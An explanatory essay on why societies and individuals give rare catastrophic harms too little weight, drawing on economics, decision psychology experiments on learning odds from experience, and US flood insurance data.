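# Why rare, severe harms get too little weight, and whether it matters who pays for them

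## What it means to give a rare harm too little weight

Tail risk is a small chance of a very large harm, named for the thin end of a probability distribution, where the rare outcomes lie. Consider a road on which ten people die every year, and a dam that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of collapsing and killing 10,000 people downstream. The expected loss from a hazard is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, which is ten deaths a year for both the road and the dam. A government that went by expected loss alone would spend as much to remove one danger as the other. Many of the economists, lawyers and psychologists who study disasters think that governments usually spend less on the dam.

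The dam's risk may get too little weight because an official who looks after the dam for forty years has a 96% chance of retiring without seeing it fail, whereas her colleague in charge of the road has to explain ten deaths every year.

Economists count both sets of deaths in statistical lives. One statistical life is one expected death among people nobody can name in advance. Anyone who decides how much to spend on crash barriers implicitly puts a price on such a life. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2012) puts the value of preventing one expected death at about $9 million, based on people's choices in other areas. At that price, it is worth paying up to $90 million a year to make the road safe, and the same for the dam.

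The harm from a real hazard, unlike the harm from the dam, also varies in size. Many hazards have a fat tail, which means that extreme outcomes are common enough to make up much of the expected loss. Most floods drown nobody and a few drown thousands, so the average loss over an ordinary decade may be far below the long-run average.

The people below the dam bear an externality, which is a harm from a decision that falls on people who did not make it and get nothing in return. A related idea is moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. For example, if the state promises to rescue the dam's owner after a collapse, the owner might cut maintenance because of that promise.

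### Three owners who leave the dam alone

Suppose reinforcing the dam would remove the danger for $20 million a year. That is far less than the expected loss of $90 million, but three different kinds of owner might still turn it down.

One owner is rich enough to pay for every death, but she thinks the chance of collapse is 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000, so she puts the expected loss at $9 million. She underestimates the harm. A second owner, just as rich, accepts the correct figure but hardly considers it when he draws up the budget. He underweights the harm, which means he chooses as if it were smaller than he believes it to be. The last owner believes the correct figure and weighs it carefully, but his company is worth $900 million and a collapse would do $90 billion of damage. Since the company can lose no more than it has, his own expected loss is $900,000 a year, and by that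 measure the reinforcement would waste his money.

These owners look the same from the outside, but they need different remedies. A better engineering study might change the mind of the owner who underestimates the risk, but it would have no effect on the owner with few assets, who already accepts its findings.

Private beliefs are the most direct evidence of whether someone underestimated a risk. If an owner's internal memos give the chance of collapse as 1 in 1,000, the problem is not underestimation. But such memos rarely come to light before a disaster, and people who would have to pay for safety have a motive to persuade themselves that it is unnecessary, so even a sincere belief can depend on who pays. *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) describes a scheme that would reveal firms' beliefs in another way. Firms would have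 to buy limited liability, the rule that shareholders lose no more than they have invested, at a price that depended only on the firm's size. Firms that thought their own business fairly harmless would be more likely to go without it, and regulators could look harder at the industries where most firms had paid.

How people treat risks to their own money or lives also helps identify the cause. If they neglect a rare harm that would fall entirely on themselves, externalities cannot explain the neglect. If they protect themselves well but leave strangers exposed to the same hazard at the same odds, an externality is the more likely explanation.

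A third kind of evidence comes from making the person who decides pay for the harm. If the thinly capitalised owner must insure against the full $90 billion, he will face a premium of at least $90 million a year unless he reinforces the dam, so he will reinforce it. But the premium would probably sway the other two owners as well, because it gives the optimist an insurer's estimate in place of her own and gives the inattentive owner a yearly bill for a disaster he never thinks about. A rise in safety after insurance becomes compulsory therefore shows that some owner was neglecting the harm, but not which one. Raising the owner's own stake without having an insurer set a price is a cleaner test.

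*The Five Neglects* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 2010) sorts the errors into finer categories. It compares people's choices with expected utility theory, in which a person gives each possible outcome of an option a value, multiplies each value by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. People can make mistakes at each of these steps.

- *Statistical neglect* is bad estimation. People judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, trust a short record, or keep an old estimate of flood risk while new building covers the ground that used to soak up the rain.
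- *Consequence neglect* is a form of underweighting: the probability looks so small that nobody goes on to ask about the size of the harm. Berger and colleagues give the example of a large asteroid, with a chance of between 1 in 50 million and 1 in 100 million of hitting the earth in a given year. If it killed all eight billion people now alive, that would still be 80 to 160 expected deaths a year, which at $9 million each would justify spending roughly $0.7 to $1.4 billion annually to remove the risk.
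- *Probability neglect* pushes the other way. In an experiment with law students, Sunstein and Zeckhauser asked how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Told about the cancer in neutral terms, students offered more to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 than one of 1 in 1,000,000. Told about it in gruesome detail, they offered about the same for both.
- *Solution neglect* is a failure to consider every remedy. Homeowners on floodplains, for example, thought mostly of engineering works and overlooked insurance, warning systems and changes in land use.
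- *External risk neglect* is the conduct of the thinly capitalised owner. Around St Louis, each riverside town that builds a levee pushes floodwater onto its neighbours, who then build levees too.

Berger and colleagues say that external risk neglect, unlike the other four, is rational for the person who commits it. It is a mistake only from the point of view of society, which also counts the harm to neighbours. Solution neglect fits none of the three categories. Someone may estimate the risk correctly, weigh it properly, expect to bear the whole loss, and still do nothing because the right remedy never occurred to them.

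### The tragedy of the uncommons

The best-known general argument that rare catastrophes are neglected is *The tragedy of the uncommons*, by the law professor Jonathan Wiener (2016). It describes how people misperceive and mismanage catastrophes that are too rare for them to learn from experience. In a tragedy of the commons, by contrast, many people each gain by overusing something they share, such as a fishery, and all end up worse off, but societies can learn to prevent this because they see the fish dwindle. Wiener names three causes of the neglect, which correspond well to the three owners. An "unavailability heuristic" makes people underestimate the danger, mass numbing makes them give it too little weight, and underdeterrence leaves those who create it with too little reason to stop.

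Psychologists use the term availability heuristic for judging how likely something is by how easily one can recall a case of it. If there are no cases to recall, the danger seems remote. The heuristic is well supported, but it produces alarm as well as neglect. Berger and colleagues point out that the world reacted strongly to swine flu in 2009 despite considerable evidence that it would not be a mass killer, while the influenza of 1918, which killed 50 million people, had faded from memory. *High impact low probability events*, a review of 109 papers by McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues (2026), reports that individuals either overestimate the frequency of rare disasters or dismiss them altogether. When experimenters simply state the odds, people usually give small probabilities too much weight, a pattern known as probability weighting. So the availability heuristic predicts neglect when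 nothing similar has happened within memory and nobody has told the person choosing what the odds are.

Institutions do have numbers, but McMillan and colleagues find that they still tend to give rare disasters low priority. One reason is that many agencies score each hazard for likelihood and for impact and then combine the scores, which can give a rare catastrophe the same rating as a frequent nuisance. Sometimes the estimated probability is itself too low. People often called COVID-19 a once-in-a-century event, but simulations by Siddhanth Sharma and colleagues in *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response* put the annual probability of a pandemic that deadly at 2–3%, or once every 33 to 50 years. They stress that any such estimate is very uncertain when the distribution has a heavy tail, but if they are right, planners who used the once-in-a-century figure underestimated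 the probability by a factor of two or three.

Mass numbing is the idea that people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of deaths, so 10,000 deaths do not seem a thousand times as bad as ten. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviews the relevant studies and defines exactly when one risk is more catastrophic than another. For two distributions of deaths, *d* and *d′*, with the same average, *d* is the more catastrophic if E[*f*(*d*)] ≤ E[*f*(*d′*)] for every concave function *f*. This means that *d* spreads the same expected deaths more widely, with a higher chance of both few deaths and very many. The dam is more catastrophic than the road in this sense. Someone who would rather live with the road is catastrophe averse, and someone who would rather live with the dam is catastrophe accepting.

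Of the nineteen results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, thirteen point to catastrophe acceptance, three to aversion, and three are mixed. When Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground, 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. In a study of road safety, Rheinberger modelled the badness of an accident with *d* deaths as *d* raised to the power γ. A γ of 1 would mean that every death counts equally, and he estimated 0.84. If we apply that estimate to the opening example, ten separate road deaths have a weight of 10, and the 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 10,000 people has a weight of about 2.3. This extrapolates far beyond his data, since his respondents were choosing between accidents with only a few deaths, but it gives an idea of how much a γ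 slightly below 1 can reduce the weight of a very large accident.

I would not lean on these surveys too hard, one might say, and Rheinberger and Treich do not.

The choices were hypothetical, and most of them put fewer than 1,000 lives at stake. The answers also depend heavily on wording. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, 78% chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, and 72% chose the safe option when the same options were described in terms of lives saved. People also sometimes accept a greater risk of catastrophe out of fairness rather than numbness. Keller and Sarin asked people to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone a small dose, leaving each with a 10% risk of death, or give half the islanders a full dose and the rest none, for risks of 5% and 15%. Expected deaths were ten either way,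 and 52 of 53 people chose to share equally, although that plan spreads the possible death toll slightly more widely.

Underdeterrence concerns incentives. Berger and colleagues explain why the usual remedies for an externality (bargaining, lawsuits and regulation) each work badly when the thing imposed on others is a risk. People can't see a risk increase, and the victims may be numerous, live under another government, or belong to a generation that does not yet vote. The argument is persuasive in theory, but its strength depends on the kind of catastrophe. Viscusi and Zeckhauser separate external catastrophes, where the sufferers had little or no part in causing the harm, from commons catastrophes, where a group harms itself. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 was external, and a single company, BP, was in charge and could have insisted on more prudent conduct. Climate change is mostly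 a commons problem. It has no single owner whom a court could make pay, so changing who pays is a much less useful test of anyone's motives.

Wiener concludes that the best reason to act early against rare catastrophes is that people cannot learn about them from experience. He gives uncertainty itself a smaller role than the usual argument for precaution does. He also expects experts to worry more than the public about these risks, whereas the public worries more about vivid, familiar dangers.

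### Lives that nobody can predict

*Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones* (Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt, 2017) is the other main statement of the thesis. It starts from the familiar observation that people do more for a named, trapped miner than for the unnamed miners whom a safety rule would save. It then divides the unnamed people, whose lives it calls statistical, into two groups. The road's victims are predictable statistical lives, since anyone can forecast their number fairly well. The people at risk from the dam are unpredictable statistical lives, since probably nobody will die but there is a small chance that a great many will.

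Lipsitch and colleagues argue that decision-makers usually take more care to protect predictable statistical lives than the same number of unpredictable ones. One cause is that common statistical methods tend to underestimate low probabilities. Another is that decision-makers often have rational incentives to act as if a small probability were even smaller. In their view, no ethical reason justifies the difference, and lives that look unpredictable to one firm may be predictable for society as a whole. They conclude that the underprotection is a market failure, which regulation or compulsory liability insurance might correct.

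The statistical premise is sound for the simplest method, counting past events. Suppose a dam has fifty years of records and its true chance of collapse is 1 in 1,000 each year. There is a 95% probability that the records contain no collapse, in which case the estimate is zero. Otherwise the estimate is at least 1 in 50, twenty times the true chance. The method is accurate on average across many dams, but its estimate is too low for about nineteen in twenty of them.

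When *n* trials pass without an event, the standard statistical correction is to use the largest probability that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no events. This is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and it is close to 3/*n*. For fifty years without a failure, it gives an upper bound of 6%, sixty times the true probability. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that such deliberate caution may backfire. They recommend starting from an estimate that includes whatever else is known, such as how similar dams have fared. A regulator who treated the 6% as the dam's actual risk would move money from the road to the dam. Underestimating rare harms is therefore a fault of particular methods, and other common methods overestimate them.

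Severity is harder to estimate than frequency. Weitzman (2007), in *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, attributes this to how little information a finite record contains about the most extreme outcomes. With a fat tail, those outcomes affect the expected loss most.

The premise about incentives rests mainly on competition and limited liability. Suppose two dam owners sell electricity in the same market. One reinforces her dam, which costs her $20 million more each year and brings no benefit in 999 years out of 1,000. Her rival can charge less, and there is a 99% chance that his dam will last ten years without a collapse, which may be long enough to drive the owner who reinforced out of business. The rival has this advantage only if customers do not care about the danger or cannot see it. Airline passengers might pay extra for safety because their own lives depend on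 it, but people who buy electricity from a dam two hundred miles away have no such reason. Limited liability adds to the effect by capping an owner's losses at the value of the company. Lawyers call an owner judgment-proof when the damages he could owe far exceed his assets, and the threat of a larger lawsuit gives him no further reason to be careful.

The strongest part of the argument is that small risks add up. A country with 1,000 such dams, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in a year, can expect an average of one collapse a year, even though each owner can truthfully say that a collapse at his dam is very unlikely. The chance of at least one collapse is 63% in any given year, and over ten years a collapse is almost certain. Risk also adds up over time at a single site. Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, notes that the US Army Corps of Engineers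 had put the annual probability of the flood that struck New Orleans in 2005 at 0.33%, which comes to almost 10% over thirty years.

### Too little by what standard

Judging a weight too small requires knowing the right weight. Expected loss is the natural starting point, and it does not imply that every danger should be eliminated. Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe the efficient level of risk as the point where the cost of one more step towards safety equals its benefit. If reinforcing the dam cost $200 million a year instead of $20 million, an owner who declined would not be giving the harm too little weight by this standard.

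Some people think that expected loss gives catastrophes too little weight. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Rheinberger and Treich quote, imagines three environmental problems: one is certain to kill 200 people, one has a 50% chance of killing 400, and one has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. Each has an expected loss of 200 lives. Sunstein would deal with the last one first, because he thinks losing two-thirds of the American population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. Presumably his reason is that a country can recover from 200 deaths but might not recover from 200 million. The American president and vice-president fly separately for a similar reason. If each flight has a probability *p* of crashing, the expected number of deaths between them is 2*p* whether or not they share a plane, but sharing raises the chance of losing both from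 *p*² to *p*.

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling argued against giving deaths extra weight because they happen together. He imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective, though nobody knows which. Each person's chance of survival is the same however they divide themselves up, but if they travel together, there will almost certainly be nobody left to grieve. Schelling thought society should encourage them to travel together. Extra aversion to catastrophe is thus hard to defend as a general rule about deaths that happen together, but easier to defend where the deaths would also destroy something else, such as a government or a society's capacity to recover. For most hazards of ordinary size, expected loss remains the better measure, and giving a harm less weight than its expected loss is enough to count as neglect.

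Some philosophers hold, by contrast, that one may ignore a small enough probability. The idea grew out of the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay a fortune to play. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed treating any probability below about 1 in 10,000 as zero. By his tables, that was roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within the next day, and men of that age do not worry about it. Under Buffon's cut-off only the first 13 tosses count, so the game is worth $13.

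Two philosophers have recently defended versions of the rule. In *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), Nicholas Smith argues that no norm for a practical activity can demand unlimited precision, so in any decision there is some probability below which a rational person may ignore an outcome. He doesn't set a single threshold for all decisions. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton argues that each person has only one life and would be foolish to devote it to pursuing prizes they will almost certainly never win. He sets his own threshold at around 1 in 2 quadrillion.

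The main reply is that small probabilities add up. Buffon's man of 56 ignores his chance of dying each day, so over a year he ignores a risk of about 3.5%. Yoaav Isaacs made the general point against Smith in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016), arguing that the rule would let a person run as high a risk as they like for as small a reward as they like. Smith answered that he doubted his view had this consequence, and that the consequence would be tolerable if it did. Whether a risk is small enough to ignore also depends on how the outcome is described. The chance that the dam will collapse this year is 1 in 1,000, which Buffon would count. The chance that it will collapse on 3 May is about 1 in 365,000, which he would ignore, and the same is true of every other date. A defender of the rule has to say which description is right without assuming the answer he wants.

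For most practical purposes, the dispute matters less than it might seem. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 is above Buffon's threshold and far above Monton's, so the dam's owner can't ignore the risk under either. But Sunstein's one-in-a-million disaster and the asteroid fall between the two thresholds, so a government could ignore them under Buffon's but not under Monton's.

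## Gambling experiments in which people learn the odds by trying

Prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of how people choose between risks, seems at first to contradict the claim that people neglect rare harms. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) argued in *Prospect theory* that people usually give low probabilities too much weight, which may partly explain why both insurance and gambling appeal to them. In one of their questions, which Erev uses as an example in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, people chose between a certain loss of 5 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. The expected loss is 5 either way, but 80% preferred the certain loss. Officials who thought about the dam in the same way would pay more than $90 million a year to make it safe.

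In later experiments, people who learned about a gamble by trying it showed the opposite tendency and gave rare events too little weight. Psychologists call these choices decisions from experience, because people learn the odds by seeing outcomes instead of being told them. Whether people give a rare event too much or too little weight seems to depend on how they learn about it.

### How prospect theory weights a probability

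Where expected utility theory uses the probability *p* of an outcome, prospect theory uses a decision weight *w*(*p*), which researchers infer from people's choices and not from what they say they believe. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated the weights for losses with this formula:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^δ / (*p*^δ + (1 − *p*)^δ)^(1/δ), with δ = 0.69

If δ were 1, every weight would equal its probability. At 0.69, the estimate for losses, the graph is an inverse S, steep near zero and near certainty and flatter in between. A 5% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 11%, while a 90% chance gets only about 77%. The estimate for gains was 0.61, which bends the curve slightly more.

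These figures come from 25 graduate students, who compared each gamble with a series of certain amounts. The median student thought a 1% chance of losing $400 was about as bad as losing $14 for certain, although the expected loss is $4. A 1% chance of losing $200 was about as bad as losing $3, much closer to the expected loss of $2. Tversky and Kahneman thought their formula was a good approximation for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and warned that very small ones "can be either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether". The dam's 1 in 1,000 chance of collapse is far below that range, so prospect theory makes no firm prediction about an owner who knows the odds.

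### Six gambles, with and without the odds

For decades, almost everyone who studied risky choice told participants the odds. One literature search found 226 problems that asked people to choose between a certain amount and a simple gamble of equal expected value, and all 226 stated the probabilities. In 2003 Greg Barron and Ido Erev instead gave people two unlabelled buttons to press repeatedly, each with its own hidden payoffs. One button paid $3 every time, and the other paid $4 with 80% probability and otherwise nothing. People chose the riskier button 63% of the time, whereas only 20% of Kahneman and Tversky's participants had chosen the same gamble when told the odds and payoffs.

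Barron and Erev's participants had made many choices and Kahneman and Tversky's only one, so repetition might have caused the difference. In 2004, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues separated learning from choosing in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. They recruited 100 students at the Technion, a university in Haifa, and gave each three of six problems. Half the students read the payoffs and probabilities. The other half saw two buttons and could press them for free, as often as they liked and in any order, to see what each might pay. When they felt ready, they picked one button for a single draw that counted, at two cents a point.

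| Option with the higher expected value | Alternative | Chose the first option when told the odds | Chose the first option after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Certain gain of 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Certain loss of 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Certain loss of 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
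| 10% chance of winning 32 | Certain gain of 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The problem most like the dam offers a choice between a 10% chance of losing 32 and a certain loss of 3. The certain loss is the better choice because the gamble's expected loss is 3.2. The gamble was chosen by 36% of the students who knew the odds and 72% of those who had sampled. Across the six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, and the rare event always had less influence on those who had sampled. The difference was statistically significant in every problem but the second.

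Nobody else stood to lose when a student gambled, so an externality can't explain the result. However, the stakes were tiny, with a worst possible loss of 64 cents.

### Why a short sample hides a rare event

The students who sampled stopped after a median of 15 draws, about seven from each button. If an event has probability *p*, the chance of never seeing it in *n* independent draws is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 10% event and seven draws, this is 0.9⁷, or 48%. For a 1% event and 50 draws, it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. It takes 69 draws to have a better than even chance of seeing a 1% event, and 693 draws for a 1-in-1,000 event.

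In the problem with a 10% chance of winning 32, 18 of the 25 students who sampled never saw the prize. In the problem with a 10% chance of losing 32, all 12 students who saw the loss less than 10% of the time took the gamble, compared with only 6 of the 13 who saw it at least 10% of the time.

People's mistakes about a rare loss don't cancel out in their choices, even though a sample average is unbiased, which means that it is neither too high nor too low on average. Suppose 1,000 people each draw 50 times from a gamble with a 1% chance of losing $100. About 605 of them never see the loss, 306 see it once, and 89 see it more than once. Anyone who saw it once has seen it in 2% of draws, twice the true rate, and over many such groups the average frequency is exactly 1%. Each person can then buy protection against the loss for 90 cents, which is a good deal because the expected loss is $1. If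 people trust their own samples, 605 refuse and 395 accept. Those who accept would have paid $2 or more, but each buys only one policy, so their overestimates don't make up for the refusals.

This happens because the number of times a person sees the rare event has a lopsided distribution. If the event has probability *p* and the person makes *n* draws, the skewness is (1 − 2*p*)/√(*np*(1 − *p*)). A symmetric distribution has a skewness of zero. For a 1% event, the skewness is 1.4 after 50 draws and 0.14 after 5,000, so the problem almost disappears with enough draws.

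One suggested reason people stop drawing so soon is that a short sample makes the choice look easy, with one option so far ahead that there is little reason to continue. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig pooled 80 data sets in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018). They found that the average payoffs people saw from the two options typically differed by about 40%, while the true expected values in problems with stated odds differed by about 19%.

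The Haifa students also seemed to rely on their most recent draws. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into an earlier and a later half, and predicted the final choice from the average payoffs in each. Predictions from the earlier half were right 59% of the time, and those from the later half 75%. A rare event is unlikely to have happened recently, so anyone who relies on recent draws will tend to neglect it, even after drawing many times.

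Wulff and colleagues found this recency effect only when participants decided for themselves when to stop drawing, and not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws, so poor memory may not be the cause. People may instead stop when one option starts to look better or when they see a striking outcome. The last draws would then match the choice because they led to it.

### When the sample is accurate

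The gap between described and experienced odds has held up well, but it is usually smaller than it was in Haifa. Wulff and colleagues assembled data on more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on how they measured it. It was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a certain amount, and about 7.5 points when both options were gambles. The dam owner's choice is closer to the first kind, because he must decide whether to pay a known sum to avoid an uncertain loss. In those choices, the gap also grew as the rare event became rarer.

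People in these studies took a median of 20 draws, and in 36% of cases they missed at least one of the possible outcomes. But sampling error can't fully explain the gap. Wulff and colleagues examined cases in which the observed frequency was within a tenth of the true probability, and a gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data. Researchers disagree about what else contributes. In analyses that estimate decision weights for people who have sampled, rare events get too much weight about as often as too little.

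Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tried to isolate each possible cause of the gap. They divided 198 people among five conditions and gave them gambles. Each gamble was a deck of cards in two colours, with a different payoff for each colour.

- One group read the percentage of each colour.
- Another turned over all 40 cards, knew that this was the whole deck, and could look back at a record of the draws on the screen.
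- A group without the record had to rely on memory.
- A group with the record saw all 40 cards but did not know that there were no others, which left the odds ambiguous.
- The last group saw only 18 cards, too few to match the true proportions exactly.

Overall, the groups that turned over cards made choices consistent with overweighting rare events 9.35 percentage points less often than the group that read the odds. The only possible cause that had a significant effect on its own was a sample in which the rare colour turned up too seldom. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects, and Cubitt and colleagues note that memory, ambiguity and the format of the information all shifted choices in the same direction.

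Their other result fits less well with the idea that experience makes people neglect rare events. They estimated decision weights from a longer series of choices and found that people who had seen an accurate sample generally still gave rare events too much weight. For a 2.5% chance of winning £16, the median weight was 9.6% among those who had read the odds and 4.1% among those who had seen the whole deck with a record. It was 1.2% when the rare colour was under-represented in the sample.

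This conflicts less with the meta-analysis than it seems to, because the gap is a difference between two groups of people, and both can give a rare event more weight than its probability. Wulff and colleagues show that people who experience the odds accurately choose differently from people who read a description of them. Cubitt and colleagues suggest that the difference is mostly that one group overweights rare events by a lot and the other by a little, and that people underweight them when their sample is misleading.

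The design of the card experiment may also have kept its participants from neglecting rare outcomes completely, because they always knew what both colours paid, whereas a student in Haifa who had never drawn the loss of 32 did not know that such a loss existed. The card gambles are weak evidence about rare disasters, because they offered only winnings and had no event rarer than 2.5%.

Psychologists in this field say people underweight an event when they choose as if it were less likely than it is. Much of the underweighting they have found starts with a mistaken belief about the odds, like that of the dam owner who thinks a collapse is ten times less likely than it is. When people had not seen one of the possible outcomes, a median of 89% of their choices went to the option with the better average in their own sample. They used poor evidence sensibly, and a larger sample would have helped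 most of them.

### Overestimating a loss and choosing it anyway

One experiment seemed to show a different kind of neglect, in which people choose as if a loss were less likely than they say it is. In 2009 Greg Barron and Eldad Yechiam had people choose repeatedly between a sure loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20. The two options have the same expected loss. On average, people estimated the chance of the large loss at about 25%, which would make the gamble's expected loss 5 points, yet they mostly chose the gamble.

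Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, reproduced this pattern and then examined individuals' behavior. They ran three experiments with 412 people, mostly using the same gamble or a very similar one. Participants played 120 rounds and saw the result of both options each time. From round 41, they also estimated, before each choice, the chance that the rare outcome would come up next.

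Most participants were looking for a pattern in a random sequence. Only 23% kept their estimates of the chance of a large loss roughly level from round to round, as they should have. The others usually thought another large loss unlikely just after one had happened, and increasingly likely as rounds passed without one. 83% of participants were less likely to take the gamble when their estimate was higher.

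Szollosi and colleagues argue that this accounts for both halves of the paradox. If people think they can predict each round, they will take the gamble whenever they expect no loss, which is most of the time. Their estimates also swing up and down, and because there is far more room above 15% than below it, the swings raise the average. When asked afterwards how many times the rare outcome had occurred, participants were fairly accurate, giving an average of about 15 when the true number was 18.

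The explanation is convincing but limited. People's choices moved with their estimates, but that doesn't prove that each choice was the best one given the estimate. Paying people for accurate estimates brought the average estimate closer to 15% but made them take the gamble somewhat more often. Still, the experiment no longer looks like clear evidence that people ignore their own beliefs. It also shows that an average of many people's answers can describe a state of mind that few of them were in.

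Language models can neglect rare events without looking for patterns. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, found that agents built on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash often gave rare events even less weight than people did, because the agents reacted mainly to the latest outcome. Newer models trained for mathematical reasoning have much less of this problem. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found that these models made choices with close to the best expected payoff whether they read the odds or a list of past results.

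### Risks that nobody has experienced

The experiments probably understate how misleading experience is for people who face a shared disaster. In the laboratory everyone draws a separate sample, so a minority see the rare loss and become more worried than they need to be. The people who live below a dam all have the same sample. If the dam has stood for fifty years, probably none of them has ever seen it fail, so there is no alarmed minority to argue with the rest. They could learn from other dams, since a thousand similar ones would have about fifty collapses in the same period, but people exposed to a new technology have no such record to learn from.

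People who work with a hazard may therefore fear it less than people who only read about it. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000. Parents who look up the side effects read that number. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children knows it too, but has a 93% chance of never having seen a case, and may find the parents' worry hard to understand. Engineers who have watched a machine survive a fault many times are in a similar position to the doctor.

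Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about catastrophes too rare to learn from. These experiments suggest that this depends on the kind of expert. An analyst who works from calculated probabilities is like someone who has read the odds, and may give rare catastrophes too much weight. An operator who has worked for years without a catastrophe is more like the students who learned the odds by pressing buttons, and may give rare catastrophes too little weight.

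The effect of telling people the odds may not last. Erev describes an experiment in which participants knew from the start that they were choosing between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. About half took the gamble at first, but after five rounds in which they saw the results, 65% took it. By then, a typical participant had a 77% chance of having seen no large loss. The two options had the same average loss, so neither choice was a mistake, but a few uneventful rounds were enough to weaken the influence of the stated odds. Residents of a town that gets the same flood warning every year may come to discount it in a similar way.

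A remedy that people feel regularly might work better. Erev's example is a fine for breaking a rule. When people are told the odds, a rare but heavy fine should deter them more than a small, certain one with the same expected cost, but the reverse should hold once they have broken the rule a few times and got away with it. A yearly insurance premium works like the small fine, but the owner has to buy the insurance first, and someone who has never seen a flood or a collapse may decide it is not worth the money.

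## Households that do not insure against floods, and voters who do not reward prevention

A homeowner who goes without flood insurance risks mostly her own money, because she pays for the repairs after a flood. So if homeowners also neglect floods, an externality can't be the main reason for the neglect.

An ordinary American home policy doesn't cover floods, and only about 4% of homeowners have a separate flood policy, according to Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) figures reported by MPR News (2025). Many of the rest live on high ground and don't need one, so a better measure is the share of exposed homes that are insured. In *Measuring flood underinsurance in the USA*, Amornsiripanitch, Biswas and colleagues (2025) compared a house-by-house model of flood damage with the records of the National Flood Insurance Program, the federal scheme that provides over 95% of flood insurance.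 They found nearly 6 million single-family houses with some expected flood loss, only a third of which had a policy.

| Houses with some expected flood loss | Number | Share with flood insurance | Share of expected loss without cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside FEMA's high-risk zones | 1.7 million | 60% | 52% |
| Outside the zones | 4.2 million | 22% | 84% |
| All | 6.0 million | 33% | 70% |

The high-risk zones are places where FEMA's maps show at least a 1% chance of flooding each year. Flood insurance is more common there partly because the law requires owners to buy it if they have a federally backed mortgage and their community takes part in the federal flood insurance program (Congressional Research Service, *Closing the Flood Insurance Gap*, 2024). The briefing's early estimates for the areas that Hurricane Helene flooded in 2024 are that 21% of people had flood insurance in the coastal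 counties, and perhaps 1–2% or less in the inland ones.

Some households go without insurance because they underestimate the risk, partly because of the flood maps. Qin and Voorheis (2026), in *Flood Risk, Insurance, and Housing in the United States*, point out that FEMA bases its maps on past floods from rivers and the sea, and leaves out flash floods caused by heavy rain. A family just outside a mapped flood zone can easily assume they are safe, yet about 40% of claims under the federal program come from outside the zones. Insurance Journal's *Neptune Flood* (2025) reports that figure, along with a survey in which nearly 70% of people without cover said the main reason was that they did not think they were at risk. Neptune sells flood insurance and ran the survey itself, but the answer is believable.

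### What happens after a flood

People buy flood insurance after a flood and then let it lapse. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2013), the economist Justin Gallagher assembled nationwide records of large regional floods and insurance policies. He found that take-up jumps in the year after a flood and then falls steadily back to where it started.

The jump is easy to defend, since a flood is evidence about the odds, but the decline is harder. Suppose a town has flooded once in 50 years, which suggests an annual chance of 2%. After five more dry years, one flood in 55 years suggests 1.8%, so a homeowner who remembered the whole record would hardly change her mind. If she looked only at the last five years, her estimate would drop to zero. Gallagher concludes that the pattern best fits people who update their beliefs sensibly but forget old floods or never heard of them. Newcomers to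 a town, for instance, may not know about its past floods.

He also found that take-up rose in communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, by a third as much as in the flooded community. The price of insurance tends not to change much after a flood, according to the American Economic Association's (2016) summary of the work, so the news alone seems to have led these people to buy it.

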